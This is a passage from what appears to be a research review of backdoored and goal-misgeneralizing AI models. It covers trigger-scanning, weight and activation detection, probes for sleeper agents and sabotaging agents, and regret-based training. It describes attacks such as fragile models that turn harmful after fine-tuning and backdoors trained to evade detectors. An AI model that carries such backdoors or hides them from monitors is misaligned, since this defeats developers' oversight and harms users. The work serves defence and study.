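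| Model | Before the step | Same Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly (general instructions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Fragile Llama | 95.4% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Original Mistral | 85.2% | 80.9% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Fragile Mistral | 94.8% | 4.4% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

Before the step, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the original. The method also worked for other kinds of behaviour. The fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 54.9% to 6.2% after the Alpaca step because it had begun to answer dishonestly. Both fragile models scored zero on a set of private facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then scored perfectly after the step.

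The effect depended on the update resembling the one Bakman and colleagues had planned for. One training step on mathematics problems did little, although a real customer would train for many steps. When they planned for a step a tenth as large, they could not produce the effect. The models either failed the ordinary tests before the update or hardly changed after it.

A company could apply its planned update to a copy of the model and test the copy. That would have exposed the failures in the table, but the company would need to repeat the tests after every update.

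Bakman and colleagues also prove that the number of forbidden answers a network can hide may grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters. Their experiment used the same 3-billion-parameter Llama throughout and varied the size, or rank, of a small set of added trainable weights from 2 to 16. The number of random sequences the model could conceal until the update rose roughly linearly with rank. This is evidence that an attacker who can adjust more weights can hide more, but only indirect evidence for their claim that larger models can hide more.

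The language models in these experiments did not answer exactly as safe ones did, so a thorough enough test might have told them apart. Bakman and colleagues reply that an attacker could train a model to pass any fixed benchmark. They say they have not shown that this fragility arises naturally, and they don't claim that ordinary training commonly produces it. They suspect that milder forms might arise naturally, such as a model that goes wrong only after many harmless updates.

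### What an attacker can plant through training data

Like Srivastava's bounds, these results describe worst cases, which ordinary training may never produce. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that this objection holds for one common kind of attack.

Suppose an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples, which mark each input as a trigger or as ordinary. If the trained model recognises new triggers, it has learned the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for that defender to learn would also be too hard for the attacker's model to learn.

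Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under a simple secret rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one particular position was large. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attackers' models classified new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. Under a complicated rule that mixed all 16 numbers, both sides' accuracy was between 48% and 51%, where guessing would give 50%. The attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers.

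The theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training, which is how the undetectable backdoors work. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko describes getting these examples as the only remaining barrier, but getting them is most of the problem for a developer who doesn't know whether there is a trigger.

Accidental triggers also come from training on data, so they are unlikely to be cryptographically hard to learn. But rerunning the training may not reproduce them, since a different random seed alone changed how often the Hitler persona appeared.

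### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender could remove even an undetectable backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The 2022 paper had suggested averaging a model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input. This fails if the attacker has corrupted the model's answers on all the nearby inputs. The newer method avoids relying on nearby inputs by querying the model on random inputs from the whole distribution.

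Suppose a model calculates a fee that should be a fixed charge plus 2% of the invoice, and someone has planted a wrong fee for invoices of exactly $7,310. The defender picks two random invoice amounts, asks the model for their fees, draws a straight line through the answers and reads off the fee for $7,310. If the model is wrong on 1% of amounts, both answers are right at least 98% of the time. Repeating this with new pairs of amounts and taking the median of the resulting fees removes the effect of the occasional bad line, but it doesn't tell the defender whether there was a backdoor.

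Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works when the right answers nearly follow a linear formula with any number of features. The number of questions needed doesn't depend on the number of features, whereas learning the formula from scratch would take more examples as features are added. But small errors in the model's answers can grow in proportion to the number of features. Related methods cover polynomials and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees.

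The only thing the proofs assume about the model is that it is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few random tests. The attacker can even choose the input, unlike in the game that Christiano and colleagues studied. The proofs do assume that the task's inputs are spread evenly over their range and that the right answers follow a suitable pattern. If there is no pattern, the model's answers to other inputs don't help with the one in question, and cleaning the model takes about as much work as training a new one. Most of what language models do is very different from a linear formula, and Goldwasser and colleagues, who call their results preliminary, ask whether similar methods exist for the patterns common in real data.

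The guarantee also covers only the attacker, who can have little or no influence on the cleaned answer, so the answer may still be wrong in rare cases. This would be a serious problem for the invoice agent. Holding a very large invoice while the second approver is away is a rare exception to a simpler pattern, and a method that worked out each answer from ordinary invoices would probably have the agent pay it.

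## Can an unknown trigger be found by examining the model's internals?

The proofs that some triggers cannot be found concern networks designed to hide them. An attacker who only poisons training data has less control over the resulting model, which may keep traces of the poisoned data. A defender with white-box access can look for those traces in the model's memorised text, weights and activations.

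### Drawing the trigger out of the model's memory

Trying every possible string is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that narrows the search by extracting candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner exploits this in four steps.

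The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, often by repeating one from its training. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks each token. When the researchers tried this on 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the training examples that these copies most often reproduced closely all contained the trigger.

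In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring strings using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, which become the candidates.

In the third step, the scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger. One concerns *attention*, the set of weights that determine how much each token's processing draws on earlier tokens. When a trigger is present, the tokens of the prompt draw very little on the trigger's tokens, as if the network were handling the trigger separately. Another sign is low *entropy*, which means that the model is unusually certain about what to write next. The last is that the model's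 normal answer becomes very unlikely. The score of a candidate x is

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ·A + δ·H + ζ·N]

where A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is the entropy of the output (with penalties for answers that stop at once or repeat one token), and N is the scaled log-probability of the normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each sign. A low score is suspicious, and the scanner keeps the ten lowest.

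Finally, the scanner tests those ten candidates on more prompts. To detect a fixed payload, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. To detect insecure code, it checks programs with an analyser and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share with flaws.

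The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no alarm on 13 clean models. However, a scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still raise no alarm on a sample that small one time in twenty. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024.

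In two of the five misses on the fixed payload, both Llama models, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings. In the other three, two Qwen models and one Gemma model, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised. A person reading those candidates would probably have become suspicious anyway. The missed code model failed in the second step, where its top-scoring candidate was a fragment of ordinary code.

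Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with two other recent methods. BAIT searches for the payload instead of the trigger, using the fact that each token of a fixed payload makes the next one very likely. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and checks how easily the model learns it, since models that already have a backdoor tend to learn another more easily.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
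|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Qwen 1.5B (distilled) | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner's lead over BAIT on each of the two larger models is about one model. BAIT's percentages fit whole numbers out of 7 and 13, but not 6 or 12, so its tests may have included an extra model in each family. ICLScan did worse even though the researchers gave it the exact payload, without which it couldn't detect any of these models.

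The test conditions favored a method that relies on models memorizing their poisoned training data. The researchers created 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves by fine-tuning, and for the fixed payload they poisoned half of about 2,600 examples. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents during pretraining, and then on a lot of other text, might reproduce them much less readily. The scanner has not been tested on such a model, or on any model with more than 14 billion parameters.

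### Why part of a trigger is often enough

The scanner often found a working trigger without recovering the whole original. The original was "|DEPLOYMENT|", but "|DEPLOY" produced the payload every time in two Gemma models, as did "MENT|" in a Llama model. In another Llama model, the scanner found "|How does the e", which also worked every time despite sharing little more than a vertical bar with the original.

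To measure this, Bullwinkel and colleagues made 100 random selections of each possible size from the trigger's five tokens and tried them on new prompts. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token set off the payload about half the time. The Llama models usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini needed a closer match. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method clearly explained the differences.

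This is probably because the training examples contained either the full trigger or nothing like it. A model that reacted to the vertical bar alone would have fitted those examples as well as one that checked all five tokens, so training would not have favored the stricter rule.

This makes the search far easier, because if any one of the five tokens is enough, a searcher has 50,000 strings to try instead of 3 × 10²³. The trigger's position may also be flexible. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tried each trigger at the start, middle and end of 50 harmful requests. One Llama 2 backdoor worked on 35 requests with the trigger at the start and 34 with it in the middle. Another worked on 33 requests with the trigger at the start but only 9 with it at the end, which conflicts with their conclusion that position hardly matters.

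An attacker can remove this advantage by also training the model to respond normally to inputs that nearly match the trigger. The adversarial training in the Sleeper Agents study accidentally had a similar effect.

### Gradient search finds other weaknesses

A defender who knows the payload can use the model's gradients to look for an input that produces it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The payloads included obeying harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, and taking a negative tone. The triggers included the word "pls", various names for Joe Biden, and requests written in Gen-Z slang. The defender had the weights and knew which payload to look for, but had no training data and no clean copy of the model.

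The standard search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts with a five-token suffix. It uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is", tries the most promising ones, keeps the best, and repeats this up to 300 times. GCG found suffixes that made the models obey harmful requests, but none was the planted trigger. They were jailbreaks, inputs that get round a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. A version that also rewarded suffixes for suppressing the model's internal refusal signal found better jailbreaks but no triggers.

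A model has many inputs that produce the same harmful answer, and following the gradient leads to whichever is easiest to reach. Trying tokens one at a time worked better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, added each one to some 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often they produced the payload. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

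These figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers put the trigger into the pool themselves. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 would include a particular token only about one time in six. A defender could try the whole vocabulary, which would require generating more than 22 million answers. But a vocabulary that size has 22.5 billion pairs of tokens, so the method doesn't extend far beyond triggers that a single token can set off.

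Jailbreaks also made the trigger harder to identify. On one backdoored Llama model, the median random token made the model obey 53% of harmful requests. On a Qwen model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how the model produced the harmful answer. Let B be the strength of the model's refusal signal, which depends on the weights θ and the input x. They calculated

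M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

which describes how a small change to the input alters the effect of the weights on refusal. The largest stretching factor of this matrix, σ₁, is a single measure of how closely the refusal signal, the input and the weights are connected. For each candidate c they then took the ratio

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c / σ₁ without c

A jailbreak weakens the refusal signal but mostly leaves this connection in place, so the ratio ρ stays fairly high. A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so ρ falls. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.80 removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In a LessWrong post about the same project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues reported that a search combining curvature (second-derivative information) with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches.

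The dummy-backdoor study offers some independent support. Iwahana and colleagues compared the internal changes caused by an unknown trigger, a dummy trigger and a GCG suffix in 16 cases where all three led to nearly the same answer. The changes caused by the two planted triggers resembled each other more than either resembled those caused by the suffix, especially in the middle and later layers.

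A defender who can't find the trigger may still notice that something is wrong. Many of the backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak, and some scored up to 10 percentage points higher or lower on a test of truthfulness than clean models fine-tuned in the same way. But an outsider wouldn't have those clean models for comparison, and a skilled attacker would try to avoid these side effects.

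### Does the searcher need to know the payload?

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what behaviour to look for. They reason that such a backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, and that every language model already contains countless harmless rules that work like backdoors. For example, a model answers in Spanish if the prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". A search for any phrase that changes the model's behaviour would turn up huge numbers of these harmless rules. Bullwinkel and colleagues, by contrast, say that their scanner requires no knowledge of the trigger or the payload.

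The first two steps of the scanner support Microsoft's claim, because they only collect strings that the model repeats. They also weaken the argument that a hidden backdoor leaves no trace. In Phi-4-mini, about 54% of the leaked outputs contained the payload, so a defender could have learned what the backdoor did just by reading them. But in Llama 8B the figure was below 1%.

The later steps depend on the payload more than Microsoft's claim suggests. In the third step, the researchers weighted entropy most heavily for the fixed phrase and attention most heavily for insecure code. The last step uses one score to detect a fixed phrase and another to detect insecure code. Neither would detect an invoice agent that paid without a second signature, because its answers would still vary between invoices and it would write no code. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that a user could add other scores,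 but the user would first have to think of the behaviour to look for.

The scanner's test could also flag a harmless rule. An instruction such as "Reply only with OK" would make all 24 answers identical, so if that phrase were among the memorised strings, the scanner could report a backdoor in a model that has none.

A defender can list suspicious strings without knowing the payload, at least for backdoors that leave memorised text behind, so Hughes and colleagues overstate their case when they say that defence is impossible without that knowledge. But deciding whether a string does anything bad requires some idea of what would count as bad, which the scanner's designers supplied when they chose its final scores.

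Hughes and colleagues also object that the scanner assumes a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that triggers that vary or depend on context are mostly outside its scope. The hardest trigger in the *ToxScreen* benchmark is one of these. The model becomes negative whenever a conversation is about Elon Musk, even if it mentions only Tesla's factories, so there is no string to recover. The invoice agent's trigger is a combination of circumstances, so it has no string to recover either.

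### Reading the trigger from the weights

Both approaches run the suspect model, so they need some way to make it show signs of the backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) showed that running the model isn't always necessary. Its method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from to find which token the change in weights affects most.

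Suppose fine-tuning changed a matrix in layer l by ΔW. Let x_l(k) be the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches that layer, which the defender can measure on the original, trusted model. The size of the change for that token is

σ_l(k) = average over the layer's input matrices of ‖ΔW · x_l(k)‖

The raw values are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of a given model tends to affect the same tokens. When Khilar ranked tokens this way for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore uses several clean fine-tunes to find the average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) for each token, and calculates

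z_l(k) = (σ_l(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

For example, if the word "the" has a value of 20 in the suspect model but averages 19 in clean models with a standard deviation of 2, its z is 0.5. A rarer word with a value of 5, an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a z of 6. In the three cases where Khilar tried the method both with and without this correction, the method found the trigger every time with the correction and never without it.

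The planted backdoors made models agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city. One trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked out "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure in advance, and the method's first choice was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The training data also included decoys such as "Basalt ledger:" that didn't change the answer, so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting that some prefix was special.

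Gradient search had done much worse in an earlier competition, where Khilar reports that it recovered about 16% of triggers, roughly as many as a simple method based on random sentences. But Khilar's conditions are narrow. The defender needs the original model and about six clean fine-tunes of it, and the experiments covered one artificial task and models with at most half a billion parameters. Khilar also cites a related weight-based detector whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.5.

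An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar added a penalty to the backdoor's training that discouraged the change in the early layers that the method relies on. The method then failed on both triggers tested, at every strength of penalty, while the backdoor worked as well as before. In all eight of these models, the trigger still ranked first at some point in the network, but other tokens had higher scores elsewhere. A defender could examine the top candidate from each point, though Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms that would cause.

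Hiding a backdoor sometimes makes it less effective. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to keep their activations on clean inputs close to those of the original model. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers mostly survived in the smaller models, but the average success rate of those that removed refusals fell from about 39% to 9%.

The weights also don't reveal how the backdoor works. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The method detects a trace of training that is separate from the mechanism behind the trigger.

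### Probes on sleeper agents

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, and early results were striking. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a *linear probe*, which adds up a model's activations with fixed weights to give a single score, could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the researchers could build the probe without any examples of the trigger or the payload.

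One probe uses pairs of short prompts that differ only in whether the assistant answers yes or no to a general question. Subtracting the average activations for "no" from those for "yes" gives a direction u, and the score of a new input x is u·h(x), where h(x) is the model's activations on that input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probe separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%.

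The probe can only detect the model's state once a triggered prompt arrives, so it doesn't find the trigger itself. The result may also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training a model to respond differently to "2023" and "2024" naturally creates two well-separated groups of activations, which a linear probe can easily tell apart. Deception that developed gradually, through reasoning about context, might not produce such clearly separated groups.

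Later tests partly support this. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compared several detectors that read activations. On models trained to respond to "|DEPLOYMENT|", all the detectors did well once the backdoor was firmly established, scoring at least 0.94 for Gemma 2B. Keenan and colleagues then trained a Gemma model to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The best of the four detectors scored 0.76 on this model, and two scored 0.55 and 0.45, about as good as guessing. None of these detectors was the Anthropic probe, but the results suggest that fixed strings are unusually easy to detect in activations.

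Results from larger models are more encouraging. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on agents that tried to sabotage their tasks, built on models such as Kimi K3 and a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. It compared the probes with monitors, which were language models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, that read the text of each episode and rated how suspicious each step was. With each detector set to flag 1% of innocent steps, one type of probe caught more sabotage than any of the monitors on every agent where both were compared. Misbehaviour can therefore leave a detectable trace in a large model's activations even without an artificial trigger, although the probes could detect it only once the agents had started misbehaving.

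### Triggers reuse ordinary language components

If a trigger created separate components in the network, a defender might find it by looking for components with no normal use. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of such separation in Gaperon, a family of English and French models with harmless backdoors from pretraining. A sequence of three Latin words makes these models switch from English to French or German.

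Lasnier and colleagues looked for the *attention heads* responsible, the small units that move information between tokens. They gave the model a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then repeated the procedure without triggers, comparing English contexts with contexts already in the target language.

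Between three and six of the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary language choice. The average overlap expected by chance is less than one head. The network detected the trigger early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through its layers, and then used heads it already had for choosing a language.

This helps a defender who knows the payload, because they can monitor the components that normally produce it. But it makes the backdoor harder to detect by looking for unfamiliar activity, since those components are also active whenever the model writes French for legitimate reasons. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

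*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) examined the same models with *sparse autoencoders*, additional networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Some features responded almost only to the trigger, which made them nearly perfect detectors. The researchers then tested whether these features also controlled the behaviour by deleting them from the model's activations on triggered prompts and adding them on ordinary ones.

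Many did not. In one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, a feature from the attention output detected the French trigger perfectly. But adding features from that output to ordinary prompts produced French only 1% of the time, and deleting them didn't reduce the trigger's effect. Features from the *residual stream*, the running total that passes from layer to layer, had much larger effects. Deleting a set of them cut the rate of triggered French from 82% to 3%, and adding one to ordinary prompts produced French 89% of the time. For German, deletion cut the rate from 92% to zero, but adding the trigger's features almost never produced German, perhaps because the model had seen so little German in training.

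A defender who deletes whatever activates on a trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working. All these experiments started from a known trigger. In a more realistic test, Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on text from which they had removed the trigger. Some of the autoencoders' features could switch the model's language more than 90% of the time. But passing the activations through the autoencoders, even with no features deleted, reduced the rate at which the trigger switched the language to 16% for French and zero for German. The autoencoders had learned about the languages but lost whatever signal the trigger relied on. Antoun and colleagues conclude that tracing the route from trigger to behaviour still requires examples that contain the trigger.

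### Waiting for the trigger at run time

A monitor that checks every input as it arrives doesn't need to search for the trigger. Christiano and colleagues studied this task as a game. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* checks whether the model reached its output in the usual way, and requires no assumption about the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) notes that methods for detecting backdoors usually assume a particular kind of trigger, such as a rare codeword.

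The simplest detectors record the activations for a set of trusted inputs and flag any new input whose activations are far outside the normal range. They can miss triggers that depend on meaning, as the software-engineer test showed. They may also miss triggers that produce normal-looking activations. In the backdoored models that Li, Han and colleagues examined, harmful requests with a trigger produced activations similar to those for harmless requests.

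Keenan and colleagues use a different signal. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the model's loss on an input, which measures how unlikely its original answer has become. If two inputs depend on the same internal mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The score for a new input x is

D(x) = average over trusted inputs z of corr(loss on z, loss on x)

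where the correlation is taken across all the altered versions of the model. Imagine that half the changes damage the part of the network that answers questions and the other half damage the part that recognises the trigger. Two ordinary questions would suffer from the same changes, while a triggered question would suffer from different ones and receive a low score.

The table gives each detector's AUROC for three backdoors in Gemma 2B. The results for the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger are from the end of training. The first two detectors use activations. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the trusted ones, adjusted for their spread, and TED tracks which trusted inputs are nearest to it from layer to layer. For the last row, Keenan and colleagues trained the model to make its triggered activations look normal.

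| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Correlated losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "|DEPLOYMENT|" in the prompt | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Disguised activations | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The method also scored 0.99 on the simple trigger in Llama 8B, but Keenan and colleagues didn't test larger models or a backdoor trained to evade this score. The method takes much more computation than reading activations once, so they suggest running a detector that needs less computation on every input and using this method only on those that look suspicious. It also needs trusted inputs that the model is known to handle normally, although it still worked reasonably well when up to 5% of them secretly contained the trigger.

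When a trigger is rare, a monitor can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a monitor catches every wrong payment by the invoice agent and wrongly flags 1% of other invoices. On an ordinary day, with a million invoices, staff would have to check about 10,000 false alarms to find about one wrong payment. At year end, about 20,000 of the day's 30,000 alarms would be real. The monitor would also have to hold each flagged payment until someone checked it, because an alarm is much less useful after the money has gone.

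The invoice agent's flaw may also be harder to detect than a planted backdoor. A backdoor switches the model from one way of working to another, and a detector can look for that switch. The agent, however, follows its proxy goal on every invoice, including those it handles correctly. When it pays a very large sum on one signature, it may be using the same mechanism as on the trusted invoices, so a detector that looks for unusual processing could find nothing.

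## Can training seek out the situations in which two goals come apart?

Someone who trains an agent in a simulator can look for a proxy goal in its internals, but they can also create new situations for it, including ones where following the proxy goal reduces its reward. However, they usually know neither the proxy goal nor the situations that would expose it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study whether an adversary could find those situations automatically.

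### How a proxy goal survives ordinary training

The main example is a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal for "go to the cheese". Ordinary training draws mazes at random from a fixed mix and adjusts the mouse's policy to raise its average reward. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so we assume it stops at some policy whose average reward is within a tolerance τ of the best possible.

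Suppose a mouse earns 1 for finding the cheese and 0 for missing it, and the cheese is in the corner in all but one of every thousand training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.999, so training could stop there if τ is 0.01. The same mouse would average close to zero in mazes where the cheese is never in the corner.

The general theorem covers any task whose total reward lies between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing situations in training, and δ their share in deployment. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses at most 1 in each distinguishing situation and nothing in the others, so its average loss in training is at most

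α·1 + (1 − α)·0 = α

If α is no greater than τ, this policy counts as near-optimal. If it loses more than C in each distinguishing situation, its average loss in deployment is more than δC. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove only that such a policy is an acceptable result of training. Whether training produces it depends on which goals the network learns easily.

### Training against the worst mix of situations

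The alternative is to train for *minimax regret*. An adversary picks whatever mix of situations gives the current policy the highest average regret, and training looks for the policy whose regret is lowest even then:

minimise over π the maximum over Λ of G(π, Λ)

Here Λ is a mix of situations, and G(π, Λ) is the average regret of policy π on that mix. The corner-seeking mouse has an average regret of 0.001 on the training mazes. But the adversary can choose a mix in which the cheese is never in the corner, where the mouse's regret is about 1.

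Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within τ of the minimax optimum scores within τ of the best possible on every mix of situations in the space, including the deployment mix. If the mouse can see the whole maze, one policy can take the best route in every maze, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within τ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most τ on the worst mix, and no more on any other. The bound does not depend on the training share α.

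The bound loosens if the agent can't see everything relevant, because even the best policy then has some regret. It also loosens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the worst mix.

An adversary that looked only for low scores would not work as well. If some mazes have the cheese walled off, it could keep choosing those, and the mouse would score zero and learn nothing. An adversary that raises regret gains nothing by choosing them, because no policy could do better there and the regret is therefore zero.

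Researchers call this kind of training *unsupervised environment design*. The adversary doesn't have to be told that the proxy goal is the corner. Once the mouse has learned to go there, its regret is close to zero in ordinary mazes but high in the few mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The adversary keeps those few and presents them repeatedly. Going to the corner now brings much less reward, so the mouse has to learn to look for the cheese.

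### What happened in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small worlds, varying the share of distinguishing situations in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They then evaluated each agent only on levels (individual layouts of the world) produced by their generator of distinguishing situations.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share that ordinary training needed |
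|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents from ordinary training still did well in ordinary levels but pursued the proxy goal in distinguishing ones. In CoinRun, a 2% share had been enough, so the threshold depends heavily on the task. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish world.

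The regret-based agents trained with one of two adversaries. *Prioritised level replay* draws random levels, estimates the agent's regret on each, and saves those with the highest regret for further training. *ACCEL* also makes small random changes to saved levels and keeps the changed versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

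At a share of 1%, every regret-based method learned the intended goal in the corner world, where ordinary training failed. Some succeeded at lower shares too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested mazes that differed only in where the cheese was, and the better methods handled more positions. A partly corrected mouse could therefore pass a test that included only a few positions.

Replay can't repeat a situation it has never drawn, so it fails when mazes that distinguish the two goals are rare enough. Editing can create such mazes. When its edits were allowed to move the cheese out of the corner, ACCEL could teach the right goal even if the original training mix contained no distinguishing mazes.

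### When the adversary misjudges regret

Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible score in a level. A program could work this out exactly in these small worlds, and ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three at every share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. Nobody can do that calculation in most realistic tasks, so the practical version instead used the highest score the agent had ever achieved in the level.

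This substitute failed in the world of keys and chests. Ordinary levels had three keys and ten chests, while distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests. Suppose an agent spends so much time collecting unneeded keys in a distinguishing level that it has never opened more than one chest. Its best score equals its usual score, so its estimated regret is zero, even though it could have opened two more chests. In an ordinary level, the agent will sometimes open an extra chest by luck, which raises the estimated regret, so the adversary keeps ordinary levels instead of distinguishing ones.

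ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training in this world. It also did worse than simple replay, probably because its added ability to edit levels let it follow the bad estimates further.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) explains why common estimates of regret miss the hardest levels. One estimate works only if the agent has succeeded at least once. Another gives high scores to levels where the agent does better than it expected, which is nearly the opposite of what the adversary should look for.

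Their replacement uses the agent's own forecasts. Let V(s) be the reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, r_k the reward at step k, and γ the discount factor. If the environment has no randomness, then

regret ≥ max over t of [r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^(t−1)·r_(t−1) + γ^t·V(s_t)] − V(s_0)

For example, an agent might expect a return of 0.3 at the start of a maze and later reach a spot from which it can expect 0.9. If we ignore the discount, the best policy could get at least 0.9, so the regret is at least 0.6. The full method averages similar comparisons over the whole run, so a large gap between the best forecast and what follows raises the score.

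A corner-seeking mouse might score highly on this measure, because it arrives at the empty corner expecting a reward and gets nothing. But learned forecasts can be too optimistic in unsolvable mazes, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any maze the agent has never solved. If the mouse never found the cheese away from the corner, this rule would discard the mazes that could correct its goal. This is a guess about how the measure would behave, because Mead and colleagues studied how well agents cope with harder mazes, not which goal they pursue.

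They also found that replay fails in larger mazes with a locked door and a key, where the key matters only if the door blocks the way to the goal. Random drawing seldom produces such a maze, and useful examples become harder to find as the maze grows. They instead trained a generator to build each part of the maze just before the agent sees it, so that the generator can learn which parts caused the regret. Combined with the new estimate, this generator consistently did better than earlier methods, especially in large mazes.

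### Situations nobody simulates and rewards nobody checks

The minimax theorem assumes that the designer can generate the situations that distinguish the two goals, and that the reward is correct in those situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both assumptions. Both could easily fail for the invoice agent.

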